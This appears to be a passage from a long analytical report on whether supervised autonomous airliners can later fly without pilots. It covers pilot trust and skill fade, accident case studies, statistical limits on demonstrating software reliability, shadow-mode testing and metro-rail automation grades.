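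Trust also changes within a single flight. Ribbit, a Toronto company that develops autonomous aircraft for remote areas, fitted a two-seat light aeroplane with software that can taxi, take off, fly a route and land. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of its tests from 2021 to 2023 with two test pilots and three engineers who had taken part. They compared each person's trust with a threshold, the level of trust that person needed to leave the software in control. When trust fell below the threshold, the pilot intervened.

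The threshold was low during taxi because speeds were low and the risk seemed small. Pilots still took over sometimes because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. These interventions came from impatience, and anyone using interventions to measure safety would have to separate them from the rest. The threshold rose during takeoff, when pilots held a hand over the disconnect switch and a slight drop of the nose after liftoff alarmed them even when it was harmless. En route, they moved the hand away. The software held its path more precisely than they did and gave a smoother ride, so they gradually came to trust it more. The threshold was highest on landing.

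The five participants scored trust only after the flights, however, on a scale from 0 to 1, while reviewing cockpit video and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour. They based the scores partly on when the pilot had disconnected the software and on the pilot's body language, so the scores can't independently explain either. The hand positions are better evidence because anyone can see them on the video. They suggest that test pilots prepare to act when time is shortest, which is encouraging. But these were a few people testing new software in a slow aircraft, and several of the paper's authors work for Ribbit. An airline pilot who has watched the same software land safely 300 times may well not keep their hands ready to take over.

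### Skills that fade

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published a short paper called *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is often harder than doing the job all along, because the situation is already abnormal and the operator has to work out what has been happening. The operator has also lost the everyday practice that kept their skills sharp. On this argument, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators practise least.

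Later research broadly supports her. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2021) cites Onnasch and colleagues' combined analysis of 18 automation experiments. As automation increased, people performed better and had less work, but they became less aware of the situation and lost manual skill. An airline could therefore see better results on almost every flight while its crews became worse at handling the rare flight that needed them.

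Researchers used the same NASA 747-400 simulator to test which skills pilots lose. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying held up fairly well. Even with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows a pilot where to steer) off, only one strayed fully off the runway's radio beam on the approach. They did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Seven misplaced the point where they should have broken off the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

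The team then made instruments fail without the usual warnings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong when an altimeter began to lag, but five did not cross-check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed the failures but had trouble mostly with handling them. Pilots whose minds had wandered more during the session also set off more stall warnings (correlation of 0.76).

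The experiment had no group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, so it could not show directly that automation had caused the weaknesses. The copilot worked for the researchers and gave no advice, which made the tasks harder than they would be with a real crew. Still, the results match Bainbridge's argument and suggest that pilots are weaker at diagnosis than at taking control.

Accident and incident investigations support the same conclusion. Cecilia Perez Gago's 2025 MIT thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, analysed how crews responded to failures in official reports from 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer aircraft responded appropriately more often. Crews handled hydraulic and electrical failures better than in a study of the 1990s, but in both periods they responded poorly to failures of instruments and navigation, and of the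 automation that flies the aircraft. These are the failures a monitoring pilot would mainly be watching for. Investigators mostly write reports about flights that went badly, so the thesis doesn't show how often crews cope overall.

### Rescues and failures

Pilots also save aircraft in ways that nobody planned. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) examined accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. They found that pilots recognized when to depart from a checklist that didn't fit, and worked out solutions to new problems by trial and error. They expect that human pilots will still be needed to handle hidden faults and unforeseen combinations of failures, even with advanced technology.

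United 232, one of their cases, is the best-known example. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the crew with no working flight controls. With help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up as it landed at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. In 1995 a NASA team landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, with software that steered by engine thrust alone. Engineers can therefore program this technique now that they know about the problem, but the United 232 crew had to invent it in flight.

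In 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and the flight control computers twice pushed the nose down over the Indian Ocean. More than a hundred people were hurt. The captain flew by hand, and the crew landed at the nearest suitable airfield without knowing whether it would happen again. The nose-down commands were brief, so the aircraft might have survived without a pilot. But the pilots could tell that the automation was causing the danger, which the computers had no way to detect.

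Air France 447 is the opposite case. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an A330 over the Atlantic for less than a minute, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never settled on what was happening. All 228 people aboard died. The crew had more than four minutes between the disconnection and the impact, far longer than the three seconds in the old circular. Holding the nose and thrust roughly where they had been would probably have kept the aircraft safe until the speed readings returned. Software could do that, so the handover to the pilots was itself a major cause of the accident.

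The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap* records. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes how a faulty sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft set off a series of warnings and then activated software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crews could switch the software off, but they first had to recognize the problem among several alarms while it kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but a congressional investigation later found that one of the company's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

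The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Aerospace America reported that the simulator tests behind the assumption had left out the accompanying alerts, including the shaking control column. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Report* examined how such assumptions enter safety assessments and how multiple alerts affect pilots. A developer of flight software could easily repeat the mistake by relying on the monitoring pilot to catch a failure, then testing that failure in isolation with a pilot who knows it is coming.

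A pilot can also be the hazard. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend, and it flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. A monitoring pilot who can override any decision by the software could crash an aircraft the same way. Software that could block a command to fly into a mountain would prevent this kind of crash, but if its map or position were wrong, it might also block a pilot's correction that would have saved the aircraft.

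### How often crews quietly prevent trouble

People remember these flights because they were extreme, which makes the flights a poor guide to how often pilots help or harm. NASA researchers have tried to estimate what pilots contribute on ordinary flights. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that aviation collects large amounts of data on failures and very little on what crews do right. They cite a finding that 20% of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to intervene. The figure comes from a 2013 FAA-published report on cockpit automation by a joint working group, which drew on observations of crews on normal airline flights.

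In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Jon Holbrook and Cynthia Null combine that figure with ten years of Boeing's worldwide jet data and the common statistic that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. ALPA, the American pilots' union, reports their estimate in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). From 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. If crews intervened on 20% of them, that is about 126,000 interventions per accident. Dividing by 0.8 gives roughly 157,000 interventions for each accident in which human error played a part.

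The arithmetic is sound, but not all of the 157,000 interventions prevented a crash. Dealing with a malfunction may mean running a checklist for a failed pump that has two working backups. Many of these actions would not count as interventions in the supervised stage, because the pilots would not be taking control from the autonomous system. Future software could probably handle many of them. Still, if only one in 157,000 prevented a crash, crews would prevent as many crashes as there are accidents involving human error. The estimate shows that crews do a great deal of corrective work that accident files leave out, but not how much of it is essential.

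It also leaves out the problems crews prevent before anything malfunctions. Holbrook and colleagues found signs of this in flight recordings. On one flight, the crew reset the speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. Pilots make such small corrections because they are flying and thinking ahead. If an airline tells its monitoring pilots to act only when the software fails, it will lose these corrections unless the software makes them.

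### What might keep pilots ready

Hand-flying is a limited remedy for fading skill because it mostly exercises the skill that fades least. Of the 16 pilots in the NASA test, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two sometimes turned both off, and none practised navigating without the computer. Practice would help more if pilots also had to work out their position, plan the descent and judge which instruments to trust. In the supervised stage they would get almost no such practice on ordinary flights, so airlines would have to provide it in simulators or set aside some flights for pilots to fly themselves.

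Simulated failures could give pilots direct practice at diagnosis. But in the NASA test, pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others. The researchers suspected that the training had covered only a few familiar failures. Unannounced, varied failures might work better. Parasuraman's experiment offers some support for this, because people who had seen the automation fail watched it more closely. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of fake weapons to keep screeners alert. Simulating faults on an airliner would be riskier, because a pilot might respond to a false fault by disconnecting software that was flying well, or dismiss a real fault as a drill.

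Better alerts help when the aircraft can identify the fault. Perez Gago found that alert messages were associated with better responses to electrical and hydraulic failures, but made no substantial difference for instruments and navigation, fuel or autoflight. An alert that a pump has failed gives the crew most of what they need to know. When two sensors disagree, an alert may report the disagreement without showing which sensor is right or what the software will do with the wrong reading. If the software misinterprets a spoken altitude but assigns high confidence to the result, nothing triggers an alert.

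A camera could check that a pilot is awake and looking at the instruments. It might have caught the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, who was looking away from the road. It would be less able to detect the wandering thoughts that Casner and Schooler recorded, because a pilot can look at an altimeter while thinking about something else. Wang and Pinto note that states like vigilance and boredom are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Attention monitoring is therefore likely to detect a pilot who is asleep or distracted by a phone more reliably than one who has stopped following the flight.

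Giving pilots something to do is the most promising remedy, but the tasks should require them to follow what the software is doing. Pilots might predict its next action before it appears on the display, check the fuel against their own estimate, or keep a diversion airport in mind. Parasuraman's volunteers monitored badly when they had other work, so paperwork or messages from the airline could make monitoring worse. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, treated monitoring as a skill to train and called it potentially the last line of defence. Training alone may not keep pilots attentive when the software almost never fails.

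Airlines could also leave some real decisions with the pilots. Xu cites an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which intermediate automation made up for the loss of awareness that full automation caused. Casner complained to Science 2.0 that designers are "using humans as safety nets for computers", and argued for work that keeps people meaningfully engaged. Pilots could, for example, approve each change of route or choose when to start the descent. They would then probably notice problems sooner, but the airline would learn less about how the software would make those decisions on its own.

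## What supervised flights can show about the software

Supporters of the supervised stage believe its main benefit as a test is that the airline can count the software's failures in real traffic and weather without each one becoming an accident. An airline's ordinary flights also expose the software to storms, radio calls and broken sensors that nobody thought to include in a simulator.

What the airline wants to know, though, is how safe the software would be alone, and all of these flights have pilots aboard.

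### When removing the pilots would help

A simple model shows what the airline would have to find out. Let f be the number of software failures per flight hour that require a rescue, and let r be the share of those failures in which the monitoring pilots rescue the flight. Let h be the number of accidents per flight hour that the pilots cause themselves, for example by overriding software that was right.

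If the software flying alone has an accident rate of f, and pilots would prevent a fraction r of those accidents but cause others at a rate of h, then the accident rate with pilots aboard is f(1 − r) + h. Removing the pilots therefore makes flying safer only when h is greater than f × r, meaning that the pilots cause more accidents than they prevent.

Suppose the software needs a rescue once in a million hours (f = 10⁻⁶), the pilots succeed in 95% of the rescues, and they cause one accident in 100 million hours (h = 10⁻⁸). The accident rate with pilots is 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in 17 million hours. Without them it is 10⁻⁶, nearly 17 times as high. Now suppose the software becomes a hundred times better (f = 10⁻⁸), while the pilots, who have less to do, rescue only 80% of its failures. The accident rate is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ with pilots and 10⁻⁸ without, so removing them would prevent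 one accident in six.

In the second case, the gain is only two accidents per billion flight hours, and it would disappear if the software failed 1.3 times per 100 million hours instead of once.

The model assumes that every unrescued failure ends in an accident, although the software might recover or a remote supervisor might help. It uses one average for the whole flight, but failures and rescues both depend heavily on the phase of flight. It also treats f and r as independent, although monitoring research suggests that pilots become less reliable as the software improves. Finally, it leaves out the data link, which an aircraft without pilots would depend on more and which could fail in ways that supervised flights never revealed.

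Another problem with the removal condition is that a crew that never rescued a flight would meet it, however bad the software was. For an equivalent level of safety, the software's own failure rate, f, has to be no higher than the accident rate of today's two-pilot flights.

Still, f × r is the rate of successful rescues, which the airline can measure directly from supervised flights. To do this, it has to fly enough hours to detect a very small rate and work out which interventions were real rescues.

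### The rule of three

If the software flies for n hours without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour, though estimating the rate as zero would be too optimistic.

The rule comes from assuming a constant failure rate of λ per hour. The chance of flying n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. Software with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this 95% confidence describes how likely the test was to expose bad software, not how likely the software is to be good. If one failure occurs in the n hours, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

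Joby Aviation's 800 automated hours are about what one airline pilot flies in a year. Even with no failures, they would show only that the software fails less than once in 267 hours. The actual evidence is weaker because Joby hasn't published how often people stepped in. It also puts a monitoring pilot aboard only for some operations, so the total may include flights without one.

A thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would do much better, accumulating three million hours a year. The world's airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, or about 80 million hours at around two hours per flight.

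These totals can be compared with two rates. The first is the rate of fatal airline accidents. In recent years there have mostly been fewer than ten a year, and eight a year is roughly one in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷). The second is the regulators' target for catastrophic failures. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that such a failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole life of an aircraft type, which regulators translate into one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹).

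| Hours without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | To show one in 10 million hours | To show one in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby's total: 800 | One in 267 hours | 37,500 times as many hours | 3.75 million times as many hours |
| 1,000 airliners for a year: 3 million | One in a million hours | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| The world fleet for a year: about 80 million | One in 27 million hours | About 4.5 months | About 38 years |

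Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that the billion-hour target is fairly modest for a fleet. A critical system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, and a hundred of them exactly at the target would together fail about once in ten million hours, which is close to today's accident rate. That rate is probably the fairer comparison for flight software as a whole, while the stricter billion-hour target suits each separate way the software could destroy the aircraft.

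If 1,000 supervised airliners flew for ten years without a failure that needed a rescue, that would thus be decent evidence that the software alone was about as safe as today's crews. The same fleet would need a century to show that genuine rescues happen less than once in 100 million hours, the value of h in the examples.

Supervised flights can never fully prove that software is good, but they are much better at exposing poor software. If the software needed a rescue once in a million hours, the thousand aircraft would have about three such failures in the first year. If pilots rescued 95% of these failures and the airline counted only crashes, it would wait almost seven years on average for the first crash caused by the software. The supervised stage could therefore stop a bad project early and cheaply.

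### Why longer testing helps so little

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. An observer who starts with no opinion about a piece of software and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of observation. More generally, the chance that the software runs for a further T hours without failing is t/(t + T). After three million hours without a failure, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 3% chance of completing 30 more years without one.

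In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. That is ten times stricter than the hourly target. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. The supervised stage allows testing across an airline fleet, which is far more copies than that, but still too few to close a gap of that size.

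Engineers could try to shorten the testing by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward, but frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli tried this projection on an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed faults. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. The early months of supervised flights would probably let engineers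 fix the hesitant taxiing and the commonly misrecognized radio calls, but leave the rare faults that matter most once the pilots have gone.

Simulation is the other shortcut, and computing power is no longer the main obstacle to it. In 1993, Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could test a flight control system much faster than real time, since it processes ten or more inputs every second. Today a developer can run many copies at once, and a hundred thousand simulated aircraft flying around the clock would complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. But the simulated flights have to contain the same problems as real ones, in the same proportions, and they leave out any problem the developer did not anticipate.

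### Adding what engineers already know

Regulators certify conventional flight control software mainly by checking how its developers designed and verified it, and have never asked for billions of test hours first. If such checks give good reason to trust the software before its first flight, fewer test hours should be enough, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to work out how many.

The usual Bayesian method requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can really justify. Zhao and colleagues use a variant called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a demanding engineering goal. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. When no failures have occurred, this distribution gives a system that misses the goal a failure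 rate only just above the claimed rate, because such a system is the hardest to detect by testing.

Their example is a self-driving car that has to match American drivers, who had about one fatality per 92 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this takes 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers needs 69 million, but one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than the rule of three requires.

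The same calculation applies to airliners. With 90% prior confidence that the software fails a hundred times less often than the claimed rate, about 7.5 million flight hours without a failure would support a claim of one failure in ten million hours. A thousand aircraft could fly those hours in two and a half years instead of ten. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, they would still need about 250 years.

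The argument then depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on simple safety systems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. An aviation equivalent would be an independent program that blocks any descent into high ground. Littlewood and Strigini were more doubtful about trusting a developer's record. If a company's last n systems all met their targets, an observer with no other information should estimate a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. Eight successes in a row would justify 90%. But nobody could have confirmed that those eight systems met their targets, for the same reason that nobody can confirm it for the ninth.

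A small remaining doubt about a safety claim can add more to the estimated risk than the claimed failure rate does. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of a new system that its developers claim will fail on one flight in a billion. An assessor is 99% sure that the claim is right and believes that, if it is wrong, the system could fail on as many as one flight in a thousand. The assessor should then assume a risk of about one in 100,000 for the next flight, almost all of which comes from the 1% of doubt. Better documentation of the original claim would hardly change that figure. The Boeing 737 MAX is one of the paper's examples of an accepted safety assessment that turned out to be badly wrong.

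Monitoring pilots could make early flights safer even if those flights proved nothing about the software, which is one justification for the supervised stage. Suppose a 1% chance that the software is much worse than its makers believe adds an accident risk of one in 100,000 flights. If the pilots rescued 95% of the failures, that risk would fall to one in two million, before adding the accidents that pilots cause. Strigini (2025) recommends backup claims, which are weaker statements about safety that would still hold if the main one proved false. The claim that a capable crew could rescue most failures would be a backup of this kind, and it would apply when people know least about the software.

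Aviation may already use early service to build confidence in its software, though without the formulas. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, noted that Airbus A320-series aircraft had completed over 62 million flights, whereas a new type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification, too few to predict such a record. They suggest that certification instead gives enough confidence to fly a few aircraft for about six months. If those months pass without trouble, they justify flying a larger fleet for the next six. In their model, the chance of completing n flights without failure is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ, where p is the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault and q is its chance of failing on each flight if it does. The first term does not shrink as the fleet flies more, and early operation gives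 people confidence about the second.

In a 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a planning method. They calculate how much more a fleet can fly before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, and each safe period increases that amount. A growing fleet uses it up faster, so the method also limits how quickly an airline should add aircraft. This is the most practical proposal in the literature, though much of the work comes from one circle of researchers. Rushby and colleagues presented their account of certification as a hypothesis to test with regulators.

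All these methods are harder to apply to the supervised stage because they start from a record of flights without failures, and an airline with pilots aboard may have only a record of flights without accidents. To identify the flights without failures, the airline has to know what the pilots prevented.

### After a takeover

If the software is flying an approach slightly too fast and a monitoring pilot loses patience at 700 feet, takes control and goes around, nobody can tell from the flight what the software would have done. It might have slowed down in time, gone around by itself at 500 feet, or run off the end of the runway.

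The same number of takeovers can imply very different failure rates for the software, depending on how many of those flights would have crashed without the pilot. Suppose pilots take over 100 times in a million hours. The failure rate is one in a million hours if one of those flights would have crashed, and one in 100,000 if ten would have.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem for a car whose safety monitor can block the driving software's next move. If the monitor allows the move, the recording usually shows whether the move was safe. If the monitor brakes and the car stops safely, the recording doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

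Engineers do this by replay. They load the aircraft's position, speed, weather and raw sensor data from just before the takeover into a simulator, and let the software fly on. This should work well for the fast approach, because the outcome depends mostly on physics and the software. Replay is weaker when other people would have reacted. If the software had turned the wrong way, the controller might have noticed and spoken up, or another crew might have moved out of the way. Wang and Pinto observe that engineers can model machines because they design them, but that people are considerably harder to model. Engineers could simulate many plausible reactions and report how often the flight ended badly, which is more honest than giving a single verdict. Salako and Muhammad caution that such a reconstruction depends on its model and may not be conclusive.

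The logs also need to record what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when a record shows a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, even assessors who try to use the record cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In the supervised stage, a log that lists both a pilot's rescue of the aircraft and a pilot's dangerous override of sound software as "intervention" is nearly useless for deciding whether to remove pilots, because the first is evidence for keeping them and the second is evidence for removing them.

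### Running the software silently

An airline can also collect evidence before the software controls anything. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software receives the same sensor data and radio calls as the crew and works out what it would do, but its commands go only to a recorder. The pilots fly as usual, and engineers later examine where the software's decisions differed from theirs.

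If the software runs silently while the crew flies and misrecognizes 14,000 feet as 4,000, the recording shows the wrong altitude beside the one the crew set. The error endangers nobody, and no monitoring pilot has to notice it. This method could also collect flight hours much faster than a fleet of supervised aircraft, since any airliner with the right sensors and computers could take part. In the supervised stage, the software could keep computing silently after a pilot takes over, which would at least show its next few commands.

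Silent running also gives evidence about pilots. Sometimes the software will be right and the crew wrong, as when it would have abandoned an unstable approach that the pilots continued. Such cases could help estimate how many accidents crews cause, because crew errors are otherwise hard to separate from everything else that goes wrong on a flight.

The main weakness is that the crew decides where the aircraft goes. If the software would have passed north of a storm and the crew passes south, everything the software computes afterwards is for a route it would not have chosen. The crew's corrections can also hide small errors. Software that drifts a little to the left on every landing might eventually leave the runway, but the drift never builds up if a pilot keeps returning the aircraft to the centreline. Engineers can compare short stretches of flight, or start a simulation at each point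 of disagreement, though the simulation has the same limits as replay.

Silent running can also overstate the danger. In real operation the software would have read back 4,000 feet, and the controller might have corrected it. Most disagreements would be matters of taste, just as two good captains might choose different routes around a storm, so someone has to pick out the few that matter.

Silent running is therefore best for testing perception and single decisions, such as understanding a clearance, spotting a vehicle on the runway or choosing to go around. It is a poor test of how the software handles the aircraft over several minutes, and supervised flights test that much better. A sensible developer would use both, starting with silent running.

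### Missing hours in bad conditions

Joby's Caravan avoided severe weather on its way across the United States, as Ryan reported, so its record includes little flying near it. Even in ordinary airline service, monitoring pilots are likely to take over when a crosswind gusts near the limit or ice builds up, and the hours they fly themselves provide no evidence about the software.

A small gap of this kind can hide most of the risk. Suppose 1% of flying takes place in hard conditions and the software fails a thousand times as often in them. Just over 90% of its failures would occur in that 1%. If pilots always took over in those conditions, the record would make the software look about eleven times as safe as it was.

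Airlines can partly deal with this by recording hours separately for each condition and allowing flights without pilots only in conditions where the software has flown enough hours. Silent running, in which the software computes alongside a human crew that flies the aircraft, also helps because those crews fly through gusts and ice.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a worked example of how far good results in one setting count in another. A self-driving car has operated safely in winter, and its assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence in the claim that it is safe in summer from 84% to about 90%, and further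 winter driving adds little. The example has the advantage of moving from harder conditions to easier ones. An airline that had tested mainly in calm summer weather could not reasonably assume that winter was no worse, so it should expect its evidence to carry over less well.

### Counting near misses

Accidents are too rare to measure, so safety analysts count the events that come before them. Suppose an aircraft flown by software comes dangerously close to another aircraft, the ground or the end of a runway once in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these near misses would end in a crash. The crash rate would then be one per 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would record about 300 near misses a year, enough to measure the near-miss rate well and to see within months whether it was rising.

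Pilot takeovers are a poor measure of the software's safety. Zhao and colleagues argue against using takeovers to measure safety in cars, because drivers take over when nothing is wrong and miss dangers that pass by luck. Ribbit's test pilots also took over unnecessarily, out of impatience. Takeovers can also become rarer without the software improving. If pilots became less attentive and rescued 80% of failures instead of 95%, successful rescues would drop by 16%. A company that had to publish its takeovers would have a motive to tell its pilots to wait longer before intervening.

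Engineers would do better to define near misses from recorded data, such as the distance to other aircraft, the height above terrain or the runway left after stopping. A computer can check these on every flight, whether or not a pilot acted. But a pilot who acts early will prevent some near misses, and engineers would have to find those by replaying the flight in simulation without the pilot's action.

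The figure of one in a thousand is harder to establish. Investigators can estimate it for human crews from past accidents, but the new software has none. Pilots often get into trouble gradually, and the early stages leave traces. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, with no steady build-up of stress beforehand. Flight software might therefore have few near misses, yet a larger share of them might end in crashes. So although a high count of near misses is good evidence of a problem, a low count is weaker evidence that the software is safe.

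### Updates restart part of the count

The rule of three assumes the software stays the same, but developers prefer to improve it every few weeks. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft received a new version each month, each version would fly about 250,000 hours. A month without failures would show only that the current version fails less than once in 83,000 hours.

Discarding all the earlier evidence would be too strict, since a new version shares most of its code with the old one. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long period of further operation can rule this out. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version of a car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality. If assessors are 99% confident that the update is no worse, they need around 19 million more miles. If they are 80% confident, they need around 170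 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because they began with a strong belief in the old version's design but are less sure that the update is no worse.

Several years of steady improvement don't solve this. Zhao and colleagues note that the latest update may break the trend, and a forecast based on past versions would not reflect the change until the next failure.

In practice, a developer can limit and separate changes. It can freeze the version it wants to certify and isolate the taxiing code from the landing code, so that a change to one can't affect the other. It can run every recorded flight through the new version before release, and then run that version alongside the old one for a few months without letting it control the aircraft. These steps raise confidence that the update is no worse, and the calculation is most sensitive to that confidence. They also slow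 repairs. No airline should leave a known dangerous fault in place to protect a clean record, so the count will sometimes have to restart.

### One fault in every aircraft

Some software faults become more likely to appear as the fleet flies more hours. Others are triggered by something that affects every aircraft at once, such as a particular date, an error in a new navigation database, or GPS interference across a region, so a thousand aircraft with the same software do not provide a thousand independent tests. A fleet that flies three million hours in one year still flies on each calendar date only once, which gives the airline just one year of evidence about faults tied to a date. Such a fault could affect hundreds of aircraft in the same hour. Human crews also make mistakes, some of which come from shared training, but thousands of crews rarely make the same mistake at the same moment.

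Engineers can look for such faults by simulating future dates, lost satellites and corrupted databases. They can also give each aircraft several programs written by different teams and let the majority decide. Butler and Finelli show why this looks attractive. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

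But programs don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. An odd radio call or a snow-covered runway could well be such an input. Testing may not reveal the problem in time. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who therefore assumed independence would overestimate the system's safety by a factor of several hundred. Littlewood and Strigini find that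 separate programs do improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Airlines could limit the damage by sending each update to a few aircraft first. A fault that appeared within weeks would then affect perhaps twenty aircraft with monitoring pilots aboard, and the rest of the fleet could stay on the old version. A fault triggered by a particular date would still affect the whole fleet if that date fell after the last aircraft had received the update.

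## How urban railways removed their drivers, or kept them

City railways have been removing drivers from automated trains for decades, while no airline has yet removed the pilots from an automated aircraft. London has run self-driving trains with a driver in the cab since 1968, and the Japanese city of Kobe has run trains without drivers since 1981. At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one metro line that needed no staff aboard, according to the latest count by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). These lines made up 14% of the world's 831 metro lines, or about 116, and had 2,279 kilometres of track.

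UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted only 64 automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018. Much of the growth since then came from new lines in Asia that never had drivers. The supervised stage of autonomous flight has more in common with a smaller group of lines, where trains first ran with drivers and the operator later removed the drivers or decided to keep them.

### What staff do at each grade

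Rail engineers rank automation by the work it leaves to people, on a scale called the grade of automation (GoA).

| Grade | Driving between stations | Doors and departure | Watching the track | Emergencies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, under automatic speed limits | Driver | Driver | Driver | Washington, 2009 to 2024 |
| GoA2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver | Driver | London's Victoria line |
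| GoA3 | Automatic | Attendant | Barriers and sensors | Attendant, who can drive the train | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Barriers and sensors | Control centre, and staff who travel to the train | Paris Line 14 |

GoA2 looks most like the supervised stage, since a driver sits at the front and can take over, but that driver also has regular work. Metro stations are about 1.4 kilometres apart on average, so every two or three minutes the driver watches people get on and off, closes the doors and starts the train again. A monitoring pilot over the Atlantic might go hours without a comparable task.

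Moving from GoA1 to GoA2 automates accelerating and braking, while moving from GoA2 to GoA4 automates different jobs, such as closing the doors safely, keeping people off the track and dealing with a breakdown. A GoA2 line can run for fifty years without showing how well machines do those jobs, because the driver does them. The supervised stage of autonomous flight would be a better test in this respect, provided the software did all of the pilots' jobs, including the radio.

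At GoA3 the attendant is often among the passengers and may not see the track. The nearest equivalent on an aircraft would be a cabin crew member who could trigger a system like Garmin's Emergency Autoland.

### How a driverless metro works

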